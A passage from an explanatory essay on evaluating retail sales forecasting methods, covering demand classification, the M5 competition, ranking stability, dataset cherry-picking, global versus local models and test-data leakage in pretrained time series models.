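$$\text{ADI}=\frac{\text{days}}{\text{days with a sale}}\qquad CV^2=\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of sales}}{\text{mean of sales}}\right)^2$$

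The second formula uses only the days with a sale, because the ADI already accounts for the zeros. *'M5 Forecasting' Challenges Data* (Joachimiak, 2022), the manual for a software package, gives the usual cut-offs of 1.32 for the ADI and 0.49 for $CV^2$. A product with an ADI below 1.32 sells on more than 76% of days. A $CV^2$ of 0.49 means that the standard deviation is 70% of the mean.

Here are ten invented days for each class. All four products sell 5 units on an average day with a sale.

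| Class | Daily sales | ADI | $CV^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 5, 6, 5, 5, 5 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Erratic | 1, 2, 15, 1, 3, 1, 20, 2, 1, 4 | 1.0 | 1.83 |
| Intermittent | 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 6 | 3.3 | 0.04 |
| Lumpy | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 12, 0, 0, 2 | 3.3 | 1.48 |

The lumpy product sells on three days out of ten, so its ADI is 10/3. Its three sales of 1, 12 and 2 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 6.08, so its squared coefficient of variation is (6.08/5)², or 1.48.

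If customers arrive at random and buy one unit each, a product counts as intermittent when it sells fewer than about 1.4 units a day. It can't be erratic or lumpy, because the $CV^2$ of Poisson sales on days with a sale never exceeds about 0.3. Erratic or lumpy sales must have another cause, such as bulk purchases, promotions or empty shelves.

The Bangladeshi product is probably smooth. Its MAPE is finite, so it must have sold something on every scored day, unless the authors or their software dropped the days with no sales. At roughly 20 sales a day, chance alone would almost never produce a zero. To be erratic, the product would need a standard deviation of about 14 units a day. Since the networks' forecasts are typically off by 4 or 5 units, that would require a very large mid-year peak.

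Smooth products are a minority in retail. In *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees*, Long, Bui and colleagues (2023) classified the daily series of Walmart (the M5 data), the Ecuadorian grocery chain Favorita, and one department of a large Indonesian online retailer.

| Retailer | Series | Smooth | Erratic | Intermittent | Lumpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 30,490 | 6.2% | 2.8% | 72.6% | 18.4% |
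| Favorita | 172,906 | 20.5% | 19.6% | 26.3% | 33.6% |
| Online retailer | 246,361 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 59.9% | 39.5% |

*Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) gives nearly the same count for Walmart, with 22,206 intermittent series out of 30,490. Between 60% and 99% of the series at these retailers are either intermittent or lumpy, and lumpy series also have many days with no sales. A test on a smooth product therefore covers a class that includes about one in sixteen Walmart series and almost none of the online retailer's.

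These shares depend on how finely the retailer divides its sales. Each Walmart and Favorita series covers one product in one store, and adding up each product's sales across stores would make many of the series smoother.

### Whether the class changes the ranking

The cut-offs come from a comparison of methods. Long and colleagues explain that their inventors proposed the cut-offs for choosing between exponential smoothing and a modified version of Croston's method, which estimates the size of a sale and the gap between sales separately. Researchers now apply them to networks and decision trees, which they were not designed for.

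Long and colleagues also compared methods within each class, on about 18,000 of the online retailer's series. Each method forecast two levels, one that sales should stay below on 10% of days and one that they should stay below on 90%. Three of the methods show how rankings can differ between classes. DeepAR is the Amazon network that Jahin and colleagues suggest comparing with MCDFN in future work. LightGBM here forecasts each level directly. The simplest method takes both levels from the product's past sales. Lower scores are better.

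| Method | Smooth | Erratic | Intermittent | Lumpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.195 | 0.345 | 0.172 | 0.267 |
| LightGBM | 0.196 | 0.207 | 0.174 | 0.203 |
| Past sales | 0.229 | 0.238 | 0.180 | 0.219 |

DeepAR has the lowest error of all the methods compared on smooth and intermittent demand, but on erratic and lumpy demand it does worse than reading the levels off past sales. A test on one smooth product would not show this. The comparison used DeepAR's default settings, so tuning might narrow the gap. It also assigned demand classes to groups of near-identical products rather than to each product separately.

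XGBoost came first on the smooth weekly series that Casonatto and colleagues averaged from Kaggle data, but it did badly on spare parts. Kislinskii and Hameed (2026), in *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?*, used monthly demand for 5,000 spare parts of Britain's Royal Air Force, all of it intermittent or lumpy. XGBoost had the highest RMSSE of seven single methods at every horizon. Three months ahead it scored 0.95, against 0.46 for a relative of Croston's method. CatBoost, another decision-tree method, was second to last by RMSSE but had the lowest MAE three and twelve months ahead. A method can combine a low MAE with a high RMSSE by forecasting close to zero for parts that are rarely needed, although Kislinskii and Hameed attribute CatBoost's result to occasional large errors.

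Adding up sales at a different level can also change how forecasting methods rank. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, studied monthly spending by the business customers of an online marketplace. The marketplace forecast this spending by taking the figure for the same month of the previous year and adjusting it for recent momentum. Among the same 19 methods at the same eight forecast origins, this method ranked second for the market total, where random swings largely cancel out, and seventeenth for individual customers. The MCDFN series may be the total for a product family. If so, the ranking of models on it may not hold even for the products in that family.

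### One supermarket, 250 products

A large difference in accuracy between products doesn't by itself mean that the ranking of methods changes. *Prediction of Daily Sales of Individual Products in a Medium-Sized Brazilian Supermarket* (Perin, Sampaio and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both effects with results for 250 products. The researchers fitted a linear regression, an LSTM and a GRU separately to each product, training each model on 365 days of data with the last seven days as input. They forecast the next 30 days, moved the training period forward by 30 days and repeated this until the end of 2024.

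Their abstract reports a MAPE of about 17% for the best products and about 44% for all products. The 17% is the GRU's average in the second half of 2022 over the 25 products with the best MAPE (the abstract calls them the best 25%, but 25 out of 250 is 10%). The 44% is the LSTM's average in the first half of 2023. The all-product average comparable to the 17%, for the GRU in the second half of 2022, was 48%.

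Choosing the products by their own MAPE also makes the result look better than it is. If a product's absolute percentage error has a standard deviation of 40 points from day to day, and days are independent, its half-year average has a standard error of about 3 points. If all products were equally predictable, the tenth with the lowest MAPEs would then average about 5 points below the overall mean by chance. The gap here is 31 points, so most of it must reflect real differences between products.

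Much of that could be due to sales volume, since even a perfect forecaster has a larger percentage error on slow sellers. The MAPE figures also exclude days with no sales, when any forecast of a sale would have been entirely wrong. Someone who saw only a product with a MAPE of 17% would greatly overestimate accuracy on the rest of the shop, but could still be right about which method was best.

The ranking of the models changes between product categories. On 50 basic groceries, such as rice and beans, the GRU had a lower MAPE than the LSTM in all ten half-years. On 17 alcoholic drinks, the LSTM had the lower MAPE in seven of the ten half-years and the lower RMSE in eight. Averaged over all products, linear regression was the least accurate method throughout, yet it beat both networks on alcoholic drinks in both halves of 2024, by both measures. With only 17 drinks, a few products could have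 decided those averages. The tables also contain at least one mistake, because the linear regression percentages for dairy products and cleaning products are identical in all ten half-years.

### Promotions and substitutes

Two products in the same demand class can still differ in what drives their sales. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied fresh food sold by a Chinese grocery company and found that promotions typically multiplied sales by 1.43. For the middle half of promotions, the multiplier ranged from 1.05, almost no effect, to 2.06, about double.

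The share of sales made on a deal varies by product. In the 1990s, Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain, sold 55% of its soft drink units on a deal, 14% of its painkillers and none of its cigarettes (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026, *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*). A comparison on cigarettes would therefore not test how well a model handles deals.

Iyer and Dabbeeru also measured how much one of their models relied on planned prices and promotions. Without this information, its error for individual products in individual stores rose by about 40% on Breakfast at the Frat, a dataset of breakfast foods and other goods, but by only 3% on the Walmart data. MCDFN has no such inputs, so it could be competitive on products like those at Walmart but, on heavily promoted products, fall well behind a simpler model that uses next week's prices.

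A product's sales also depend on competing products. If one brand of yoghurt is half price, customers may buy it instead of another brand, and the second brand's own sales history won't explain the drop. To allow for this at Dominick's, Iyer and Dabbeeru estimate how much of the extra sales from promotions the whole category keeps, then scale down the forecasts for individual products to match. This correction can help with one of thirty yoghurts but not with a product that has no close substitutes, and a benchmark on a single series can't test it.

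### Stockouts that hide demand

Sales equal demand only while there is stock. Suppose customers want 20 packets a day on average, with Poisson variation, and the shop starts every day with exactly 20. It can't sell more than 20 on days when customers want more, so average sales fall to about 18.2. If forecasts are scored against sales, a model that correctly forecasts average demand of 20 will have an MSE about 3 higher than one that forecasts 18.2. This difference is many times MCDFN's lead over the RNN, and choosing the model with the lower MSE would keep the shop understocked.

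Most retail datasets don't record when products ran out. FreshRetailNet-50K records this hourly in 50,000 series covering 863 perishable products in 898 stores. On average, fewer than 2% of products were out of stock after the 6 a.m. delivery, but 26% were by 8 p.m. Wang and colleagues used the hours with stock to estimate what customers would have bought in the hours without it. They then compared three forecasting methods, fitted either to the recorded sales or to the estimated demand, and scored them only on periods without stockouts.

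One method averages past days with similar promotions and weather. DLinear is a simple linear model that treats trend and season separately. The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) is a neural network that can use planned promotions. The table gives the total error as a percentage of total sales, using one of the four tested ways of restoring demand.

| Method | Recorded sales: fast sellers | Recorded sales: slow sellers | Restored demand: fast sellers | Restored demand: slow sellers |
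|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar days | 27.4% | 38.3% | 24.0% | 37.9% |
| DLinear | 25.7% | 39.8% | 23.6% | 40.7% |
| TFT | 28.0% | 37.0% | 23.0% | 37.3% |

With recorded sales, the models' ranking on slow sellers is the reverse of their ranking on fast sellers. With restored demand, the TFT ranks first on both. Stockouts distorting the data may therefore explain part of the apparent difference between fast and slow products. This result isn't firm, because DLinear stayed narrowly ahead of the TFT on fast sellers with two of the other three ways of restoring demand. The data cover only three months, from March to June 2024.

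The public record of the Bangladeshi product has no stock column, so we can't tell how many of its low-sales days were stockouts. Even if none were, a different network could be more accurate for another product that often sells out.

### Short histories and new items

Five years of daily sales is a long record for a product. In the Dominick's categories that Iyer and Dabbeeru studied, 11 to 21% of the series had started less than 26 weeks before the forecast. The MCDFN procedure wouldn't run on a product with 26 weeks of sales, because the last 10% of the record would be 18 days and one window takes 60. A product would need about 600 days of sales for the procedure to run. A retailer could change the split, but no local network can learn a yearly peak from less than a year of data.

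Iyer and Dabbeeru provide the most detailed comparison by kind of product. They used nine data sets from four retailers: Walmart, Favorita, Breakfast at the Frat and six Dominick's categories. They compared LightGBM with what they call a world model, a neural network that keeps a description of each item and updates it one period at a time using the planned prices and promotions. Both models are global, and Iyer and Dabbeeru tuned them with the same search procedure. The table shows the number of data sets on which each model was clearly more accurate, meaning that a 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

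| Kind of product or period | World model ahead | LightGBM ahead | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 26 weeks of history | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Longer history | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Slow sellers | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Fast sellers | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Price never cut | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Price cut in at least a quarter of periods | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| During price cuts | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The fast sellers are the items that together make up 80% of units sold. On Walmart products with a short history, the world model's error was 0.87 and LightGBM's was 1.02. At Favorita, the errors were 0.54 and 0.67.

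For five of the data sets, the authors also left a fifth of the items out of training, then gave both models those items' recent sales and tested their forecasts for them. The world model's scaled error on these items was 0.008 to 0.040 higher than when it had trained on them. LightGBM's was 0.058 to 0.311 higher, and on one data set its forecasts came to only 66% of actual sales.

Most of this loss came from using each item's label as an input, because LightGBM had not been trained on these labels. Without the label, its loss shrank to between 0.002 and 0.061, but the world model was still clearly more accurate on four of the five data sets and about as accurate on the Walmart data. On items it had been trained on, LightGBM did worse without the label. It therefore needs different settings for familiar and unfamiliar products, which a test on a single familiar product can't show.

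Which model forecasts better evidently depends on the retailer as well as the kind of product. Across eleven kinds of product and period, the world model was clearly ahead on nine at Walmart and all eleven at Favorita, but behind on most at Frat and in five of the six Dominick's categories. With only four retailers to compare, Iyer and Dabbeeru couldn't determine why the retailer matters.

They acknowledge other limits. Six of the nine data sets come from one chain, and they chose four of those six because the world model had done badly there in an early run. They added several of the comparisons by product type after seeing the first results. The items they kept out of training were existing products with recent sales, so the test doesn't cover products on their first day in the shop. None of the data sets include stock levels. They advise other retailers to repeat every comparison on their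 own data, including those their preferred models lost.

### When a ranking does carry over

A result on one product can still be useful for some others. Two brands of rice in the same shop share a calendar, customers and probably a pattern of promotions. If both have sold steadily for five years, the best method for one is unlikely to be terrible for the other.

The evidence from Dominick's partly supports this. On fast sellers, LightGBM was clearly ahead in five of the six categories, so a retailer who had tested only one category would usually have chosen the better model for the others. The exception was bottled juice, where the world model was ahead, even though LightGBM was ahead on soft drinks, which most people would consider the closest match. Products that seem alike to a shopper can still differ in the things that decide how the models rank, such as how often the shop cuts their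 prices.

Large leads should also survive a change of product more often than small ones. In the Brazilian supermarket, both networks had a lower RMSE than linear regression in every half-year in seven of the eight categories, often by a wide margin. Those margins are a little suspicious, because all three methods received the same seven days of sales and faced the same random variation. A weakness in the regression's setup would carry over to every product, just as a real advantage of the networks would. The same caution applies to MCDFN's large lead over the vanilla LSTM, which may have had only six tuning trials. A much smaller difference between products would be enough to erase MCDFN's lead of less than 1% over the RNN.

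Some methods do well on many kinds of product. At the Indonesian retailer, LightGBM was at or near the top in all four demand classes, even though DeepAR's position changed completely. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's study, the plain average of the world model's and LightGBM's forecasts had a lower error than either model alone in eight of the nine data sets for fast sellers, and in eight of the nine for slow sellers. On later periods kept out of tuning, the average was more accurate than both models on only three of eight data sets, but it was never the least accurate of the three. MCDFN also combines several models, so it may be similarly steady, but it would need testing on more than one product to establish this.

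## What testing on many series has shown

A study of one product estimates a single value of $d(i)$, the difference between two methods' long-run errors on product $i$, while a study of many products shows how much this value varies. Suppose a new method lowers the error by 10% on 70 products out of 100 and raises it by 10% on the other 30. The average improvement is 4%, but an accurate study of a single product would find either a 10% improvement or a 10% deterioration, depending on the product. A retailer who has tested all 100 can look for what the 30 products with higher errors have in common. If most of them are new products, she can keep the old method for new products and use the new one for the rest.

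Global models learn from many products at once, so only a test on many series can evaluate them fairly. A global model trained on one series is just a local model, and the test can't show what it would have gained from the other products.

### The M5 competition

The best-known test of this kind in retail is M5, which ran on Kaggle from March to June 2020. *The M5 Accuracy competition*, by the organisers Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), describes the data and results. Walmart supplied daily sales of 3,049 products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin, along with prices and a calendar of events. This gave 30,490 product-store series of up to 1,969 days. The organisers also summed these series by product, department, category, store and state, which brought the total to 42,840 series on 12 levels.

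Teams received the first 1,913 days of data and forecast the next 28, and a public leaderboard showed their scores. The organisers then released those 28 days and asked for forecasts of the following 28, from 23 May to 19 June 2016. They hid the scores for this second period until the competition was over, so nobody could tune a model on the test days. Many teams misjudged which of their forecasts would do well. Of the 672 teams with at least one set of forecasts that would have beaten the best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks, only 415 had chosen such a set as their final entry.

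The score was a weighted average of the RMSSE over all 42,840 series. The 12 levels of aggregation counted equally, and within each level a series was weighted by its share of revenue in the last 28 days of training. The nine most aggregated levels therefore carried three quarters of the weight, although they contain only 154 series. The single series for total sales counted as much as all 30,490 product-store series together.

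Of the 5,507 teams, 48% beat the naive forecast, 36% beat the seasonal naive forecast and 7.5% beat the best benchmark, which applied exponential smoothing to each product-store series and added up the forecasts. The winner, YeonJun Im, had an error score 22.4% lower than that benchmark's. He built 220 LightGBM models and forecast each series with the simple average of six of them. Four of the top five teams used LightGBM. The third-placed team averaged the forecasts of 43 neural networks with LSTM layers.

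The size of the improvement depended heavily on the level. This table gives the scores at the two ends, partly worked out from percentages in the organisers' paper:

| Method | Total sales of the ten stores | One product in one store |
|---|---|---|
| M5 winner | 0.199 | 0.884 |
| Exponential smoothing (best benchmark) | 0.426 | 0.915 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.560 | 1.176 |
| Croston's method | 0.900 | 0.926 |

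The winner's error was 53% lower than the benchmark's on total sales but only about 3% lower on single products in single stores. The average improvement of the top 50 teams also fell, from 40% on total sales to 3% on the three product levels. Most of the variation in one product's daily sales is random, so a better model can reduce the error only slightly. A shop manager who orders product by product should therefore expect a gain closer to 3% than to 22%.

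The ranking of the simple methods changes too. The seasonal naive forecast is far more accurate than Croston's method on total sales, which have a strong weekly pattern, but far less accurate on single products, where it repeats the random variation of one day.

An average over thousands of series can also hide failures. Makridakis and colleagues ranked the top 50 teams and the benchmark on each series separately, then averaged the ranks so that every series counted equally. By this measure, the winner came 13th among the teams and the runner-up 47th. The benchmark, plain exponential smoothing, had a better average rank than nine of the 50 teams, including the runner-up. The runner-up's forecasts were excellent for states, categories and departments, which carried most of the weight in the competition's score.

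Revenue weights make failures on slow sellers especially hard to see. Suppose the slower half of the products brings in 10% of revenue. Across the three product levels, they would carry 2.5% of the total weight. If a method's error on them rose by 10% while its forecasts of totals stayed as accurate, its overall score would worsen by less than half a percent. A retailer that mainly cares about revenue may accept this, but a manager responsible for the slow sellers would want a separate score for them.

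### How stable the M5 ranking is

The M5 test has $I=30{,}490$ product-store series and $T=1$ test period in the variance formula for the average gap between two models. Having so many series reduces the uncertainty from the choice of products, at least among those Walmart sells, but not the uncertainty from the choice of period. A cool June would affect ice cream, sunscreen and garden chairs in many stores at once, so the errors on the 30,490 series aren't independent. The test period also contains no Christmas or back-to-school weeks.

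Two of the authors of the forecasting tutorial, Hewamalage and Bergmeir, had already looked into this with other colleagues. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, define the *rank stability* of a test as the average similarity between the rankings it produces on equivalent datasets. Equivalent datasets are those to which people would want to apply the result, such as sales from similar shops or from another month. They measure similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which for $n$ methods without ties is

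$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_j \delta_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $\delta_j$ is the difference between method $j$'s two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If five methods finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on one dataset and C, A, E, B, D on another, the squared differences add up to 14 and $\rho$ is 0.3.

They had no second Walmart, so they made equivalent datasets by cutting M5 in two:

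1. Divide the 30,490 product-store series at random into two halves of 15,245.
2. Add up the sales within each half to form the higher levels.
3. Rank the leading teams' forecasts on each half and calculate $\rho$ between the two rankings.
4. Repeat with new random halves, 76 times in all, and average the results.

| Error measure | Stability, top 5 teams | Stability, top 50 teams |
|---|---|---|
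| M5's own score | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| RMSSE without revenue weights, levels counting equally | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Total absolute error divided by total sales, levels counting equally | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| RMSSE with all series counting equally | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With M5's own score, the order of the top five on one half of the products is a poor predictor of their order on the other half, even though each half has more than 15,000 series. This is largely because the weights let a few aggregated series and a few expensive products make up most of the score, so the effective number of series is small. Combining the levels also makes the ranking less stable. The stability of M5's measure for the top 50 was between 0.60 and 0.93 on any one level, but 0.56 for all levels together. The authors think this is because teams that did well on totals tended to do badly on single products, so small changes in the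 data could change the ranking.

Next they used all the series to compare the models' ranking in the first 14 days of the test period with their ranking in the last 14. With M5's measure, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.14, and none of the nine measures they tried gave more than 0.10. On the product-store level alone, M5's measure gave 0.74, so the rankings on single products were much more stable over time than the overall ranking. Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that a ranking over 28 days is very unlikely to hold in other periods.

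That may be too pessimistic. As they point out, the first fortnight was forecast 1 to 14 days ahead and the second 15 to 28 days ahead, so some teams may have been better at short horizons. They also selected the top 50 teams by combined score for both fortnights, so a team with a poor first fortnight needed a good second one to qualify. This selection lowers the correlation between the fortnights and can even make it negative. It lowers the correlation between random halves of the products in the same way, and probably affects M5's own score most, because that score decided who was in the top 50. Among all 5,507 teams, the good ones would surely have stayed ahead of the bad ones more often.

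The study doesn't overturn M5's main result. The winner's score was only 1.5% lower than the runner-up's, and another month could easily have reversed their order. But the winner's score was 22% lower than the best benchmark's, and several other teams using decision trees had similar leads over that benchmark. The authors expect broad conclusions of that kind to hold.

They also warn that a stable ranking can be useless, as an alphabetical ranking of the teams would be. The sMAPE was among the most stable measures in their tests, but for single products in single stores, every team could have improved its sMAPE by forecasting zero every time.

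### Choosing the datasets

M5 is one large dataset from one retailer. Researchers who propose a general forecasting method usually test it on several datasets from different fields, and their choice of datasets can decide which method wins. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much this choice can affect the result. They compared 13 models, seven classical methods such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing and six neural networks. They report using 13 datasets, although the table describing them has 14 rows. M5 is one of the datasets, and the largest has 48,000 series. Two others, ETTh1 and ETTh2, contain a single hourly series each, so some of the evidence comes from single-series benchmarks.

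The study ranked 13 models by sMAPE on subsets of the datasets and looked for the subset most favourable to each model. With four well-chosen datasets, 6 of the models (46%) could come first and 10 (77%) could finish in the top three. With three datasets, 7 (54%) could come first and 12 (92%) could finish in the top three. Even with six datasets, 10 (77%) could finish in the top three. The papers that the study reviews typically use three to six datasets.

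Some models benefit more than others from a favourable choice of datasets. Exponential smoothing and NHITS, a recent neural network, had the best median rank over all the datasets, and the rank of exponential smoothing varied less. Two other networks, TCN and Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last. By choosing favourable datasets, a researcher could have presented Informer as the best model even with five datasets, and TCN even with six. DeepAR was consistently the worst model in this comparison, although it had the lowest error on smooth and intermittent products at the Indonesian online retailer.

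Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" for both deliberate and random selection of a few datasets, but the two have very different effects. Suppose model A is better than model B on nine of 13 datasets and B is better on the other four. A supporter of B can choose the four on which B wins and report a score of 4 to 0. But B is ahead in only 37 of the 715 possible sets of four, so someone who draws four at random has a 5% chance of finding B ahead, a 65% chance of finding A ahead and a 30% chance of a tie.

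More datasets help whether they are drawn at random or chosen by B's supporter. With six drawn at random, B would be ahead only 2% of the time. A supporter who chose the datasets could still report a score of 4 to 2 with six, or 4 to 3 with seven, and would lose the lead only with eight. The usual statistics can estimate how often a random sample misleads by bad luck, but they can't correct for a choice that someone made after seeing the results.

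The 46% is therefore the share of models that have at least one favourable set of four datasets, not the chance that an honest study names the wrong winner. According to the abstract, going from three to six datasets also cuts the risk of wrongly identifying a model as the best by about 40%. The body of the paper doesn't explain the calculation. If the number of models that could come first fell from seven to four, the reduction would be 43%, and the abstract's figure would also describe what someone could do by deliberately choosing datasets to favour a model.

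In practice, most researchers probably do neither. They use the datasets that earlier papers used, which makes comparison easier but means that whole groups of papers share the same gaps. The ETT series, for example, became popular after their release with the Informer model.

### Small sets that preserve a ranking

Testing on every dataset can take a lot of computation, so it helps to know which few give the same ranking of models as the full collection. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, compared several ways of choosing them. One of the more successful is *farthest-first* selection, which describes each dataset by a list of numbers, starts with the most unusual dataset, and repeatedly adds the one that differs most from those already chosen. The choice depends only on the data, not on any model's results, so nobody can use it to favour a model.

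They tried this in three fields, none of which was forecasting. The closest was time series classification, where a model assigns a whole series to a category, such as a type of heartbeat. In a test of 35 methods on 112 datasets, their best strategy needed only five datasets to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from all 112. Random choice did almost as well, with an average correlation of about 0.92 over sets of 2 to 20 datasets, compared with about 0.95 for the best strategy. For recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users, farthest-first selection was no better than random choice by this measure. Both averaged about 0.82.

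With 35 methods, a correlation of 0.95 also allows a typical method to move by about three places, so the leader on the small set may be third or fourth on the full one. In time series classification, most of the strategies needed around 11 or more datasets to make a correlation of 0.90 reasonably certain.

A retailer could apply the same idea to products by describing each one by its average sales, its share of days without a sale, the strength of its yearly pattern and how much of it sells on promotion, then testing on 20 products that differ as much as possible. This would probably expose weaknesses sooner than testing on 20 similar best-sellers. But a sample chosen for variety contains too many unusual products for its average error to be a fair estimate for the whole shop. Gusev and Zaytsev also found that the method works only if the descriptions capture what makes models succeed or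 fail, and nobody knows yet which descriptions do that for retail sales.

### Local and global models at a large retailer

All of the top 50 teams in M5 used models that learn across series. This can help when a single product has too few sales to give a good estimate of an effect such as the difference between Saturday sales and sales on other days. A product that sells one unit a day has only about 26 Saturday sales after 26 weeks. With Poisson variation, an estimate of the Saturday effect from its own record will typically be off by about 21 percentage points. If the true effect varies between products with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average effect over a thousand products will typically be off by only about 5 points for this product.

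For a product that sells 20 a day and has a five-year record, the estimate from its own sales is off by only 1.5 points, and the average of other products would be worse. A good global model can handle both cases, because it also uses the product's recent sales and can learn how much weight to give them. But the second product closely resembles the Bangladeshi one. Long, smooth series like these are the most common choice for single-series benchmarks, and a global model has the least to gain on them.

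*Intermittent time series forecasting* (2026) reports that both theory and experiments have shown that global models can beat local ones even when the series are unrelated. One reason is that a model fitted to thousands of series can't easily memorise the noise in any of them. The paper also notes that most comparisons have used smooth series, or have scored only a single forecast for each day and not the range in which sales might fall.

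A single global model can also reduce tuning. The winner of VN2, a more recent competition on forecasting and ordering stock, used one, and explains in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) that fitting a separate model to each of the competition's many varied series would have required extensive tuning.

M5 doesn't isolate the effect of learning across series, because the leading teams also had prices and events as inputs and used more flexible models than the benchmarks. Still, the team that came third out of 5,507 used LSTM networks, the same family as the vanilla LSTM that came last in the MCDFN study. The two tests differ in many ways, but a result from one series is a poor guide to what LSTMs can do with thousands of series.

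A study at a large retailer in Southeast Europe seems at first to point the other way. Hobor, Brčić and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting*, forecast 46,841 series of hygiene products in 446 stores. They compared "local" models, one for each of 27 product groups, with "global" models trained on the whole category. The table shows the RMSE of weekly sales:

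| Model | One model per product group | One model for the category |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 4.83 | 5.05 |
| LightGBM | 4.85 | 4.95 |
| TFT (neural network) | 7.77 | 14.06 |

All three did better with separate models for each group than with one model for all 46,841 series. But each group contains about 1,700 series on average, so the "local" models are still global in the usual sense, and the study doesn't show how a separate model for each series would have done. The M5 winner avoided the same choice by averaging models trained on whole stores with models trained on a category or a department within a store.

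The gap between decision trees and neural networks is harder to interpret because the trees forecast one day ahead and received the latest sales each day, while the networks forecast all 182 days at once. Hobor and colleagues report that the networks did no better when they forecast day by day, which partly resolves this problem. They don't report how well the trees would forecast 182 days ahead, which a buyer planning half a year in advance needs to know. The results may also contain a mistake, because two different networks, N-BEATS and N-HiTS, have identical figures on all eight measures when trained on the whole category.

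The results also changed with how the authors handled missing data. When they filled the gaps in the training data with estimates from another neural network, LightGBM's error for separate groups more than doubled, from 4.85 to 10.76. In the whole-category version with filled gaps, all three networks beat LightGBM but not XGBoost. The authors acknowledge that their averages may hide differences between kinds of product and that the findings may not apply to other retailers.

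### Pretrained models that may have seen the test data

In the last few years, companies and universities have trained global models on millions of series from many fields. These *pretrained* models, such as Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai, can forecast a new series from its history without being fitted to it. A test of a pretrained model is fair only if the model was not trained on the test series. This is often hard to establish because developers collect their training data from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks.

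Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 pretrained models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been used to train any model. Some datasets used to train one model were used to test another. This overlap is hard to detect from dataset names, since one dataset on electricity use circulates under at least three names.

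They distinguish two kinds of leakage. In *direct leakage*, the test series itself is in the training data. In *indirect leakage*, the training data contain other series from the same dates that reacted to the same events. They describe an experiment by other researchers on public transport in Madrid, in which a model forecast metro journeys without training on metro data. Its MAE was 248 when it learned about the test days from bus, road and train journeys in its training data, and 439 when those series stopped before the test period.

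The Madrid series were an extreme case because they were all closely related. Meyer and colleagues therefore tried a weaker version of the test with the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained a small network on 484 series, including seven stock indices, to forecast an eighth index, the S&P 500. Extending the training data for the seven indices through 2020 lowered the average error during the crash by about 12%, from 217 to 190. The network did better with the extended data in eight of ten training runs.

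Indirect leakage can affect any global model, including one that a retailer trains on its own sales. Suppose an analyst trains a model on 80% of the products and tests it on the other 20% over the same dates. The model has already learned from the training products that one week in June was unusually busy. To prevent this, she has to end the training data for every product before the test period begins.

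It is less clear how much direct leakage improves a pretrained model's score. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) tested Chronos on 299 stretches of daily US rainfall records that were in its training files and 300 from gauges in the same network that weren't. Chronos did slightly worse on the data it had seen, apparently because that rainfall was harder to predict. Five models whose published training data don't include these gauges showed the same gap. After adjusting for difficulty, they estimate that any advantage from having seen the data was below 5.2% of Chronos's error on its own training measure, or 5.7% if they allow for neighbouring gauges recording the same storms.

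They also continued training several models on data with planted copies of series. A planted series became measurably easier to forecast after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, but Moirai showed no effect even after 320. Chronos probably saw each day of the rainfall records only about once in its original training.

This is reassuring, but it covers rainfall, not sales, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that leakage is harmless in general. An upper limit of 5% is also large compared with many of the differences forecasters argue about, and could easily explain a lead of 2%, though not one of 20%.

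In their study, about 73% of the days in the rainfall data were dry, so Chronos's median forecast was zero on most days. Its MASE was 0.6398, exactly the same as that of a forecast of zero every day. Models of different sizes had the same MASE on more than 97% of the series. Tests on a product that sells on one day in four could produce the same result, and a researcher might then conclude that several models are equally good when MASE can't show whether they are.

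Some developers remove benchmark data before training. For *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026), Saha and Shmakov of Walmart drew more than 30 million series from public collections and excluded the datasets that overlapped with their benchmarks. This addresses direct leakage, but the training data can still contain other series from the same dates as the benchmarks. Meyer and colleagues recommend testing only on data from after the latest date in any of the compared models' training sets. A retailer can do this fairly easily by storing each model's forecasts today and scoring them against her own sales next month.

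## From a sample of products to a claim about products in general

A retailer who scores stored forecasts against next month's sales gets a fair result for the products she scored. To say anything about other products, she has to treat the scored products as a sample and know which larger group of products they were drawn from.

### Which products the claim covers

A general claim needs a *population*, meaning the products, stores and dates to which it applies. "Every product our 200 stores sold in 2025" is a population because someone could print the list and draw from it at random. "Retail demand" is too vague to list. Hyndman recommends that organisers of forecasting competitions define their population carefully. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) show why in *The future of forecasting competitions*, where they write that results from M5's ten Walmart stores in 2016 would not necessarily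 apply to a Chinese grocer in the same year or to another American one in 2021.

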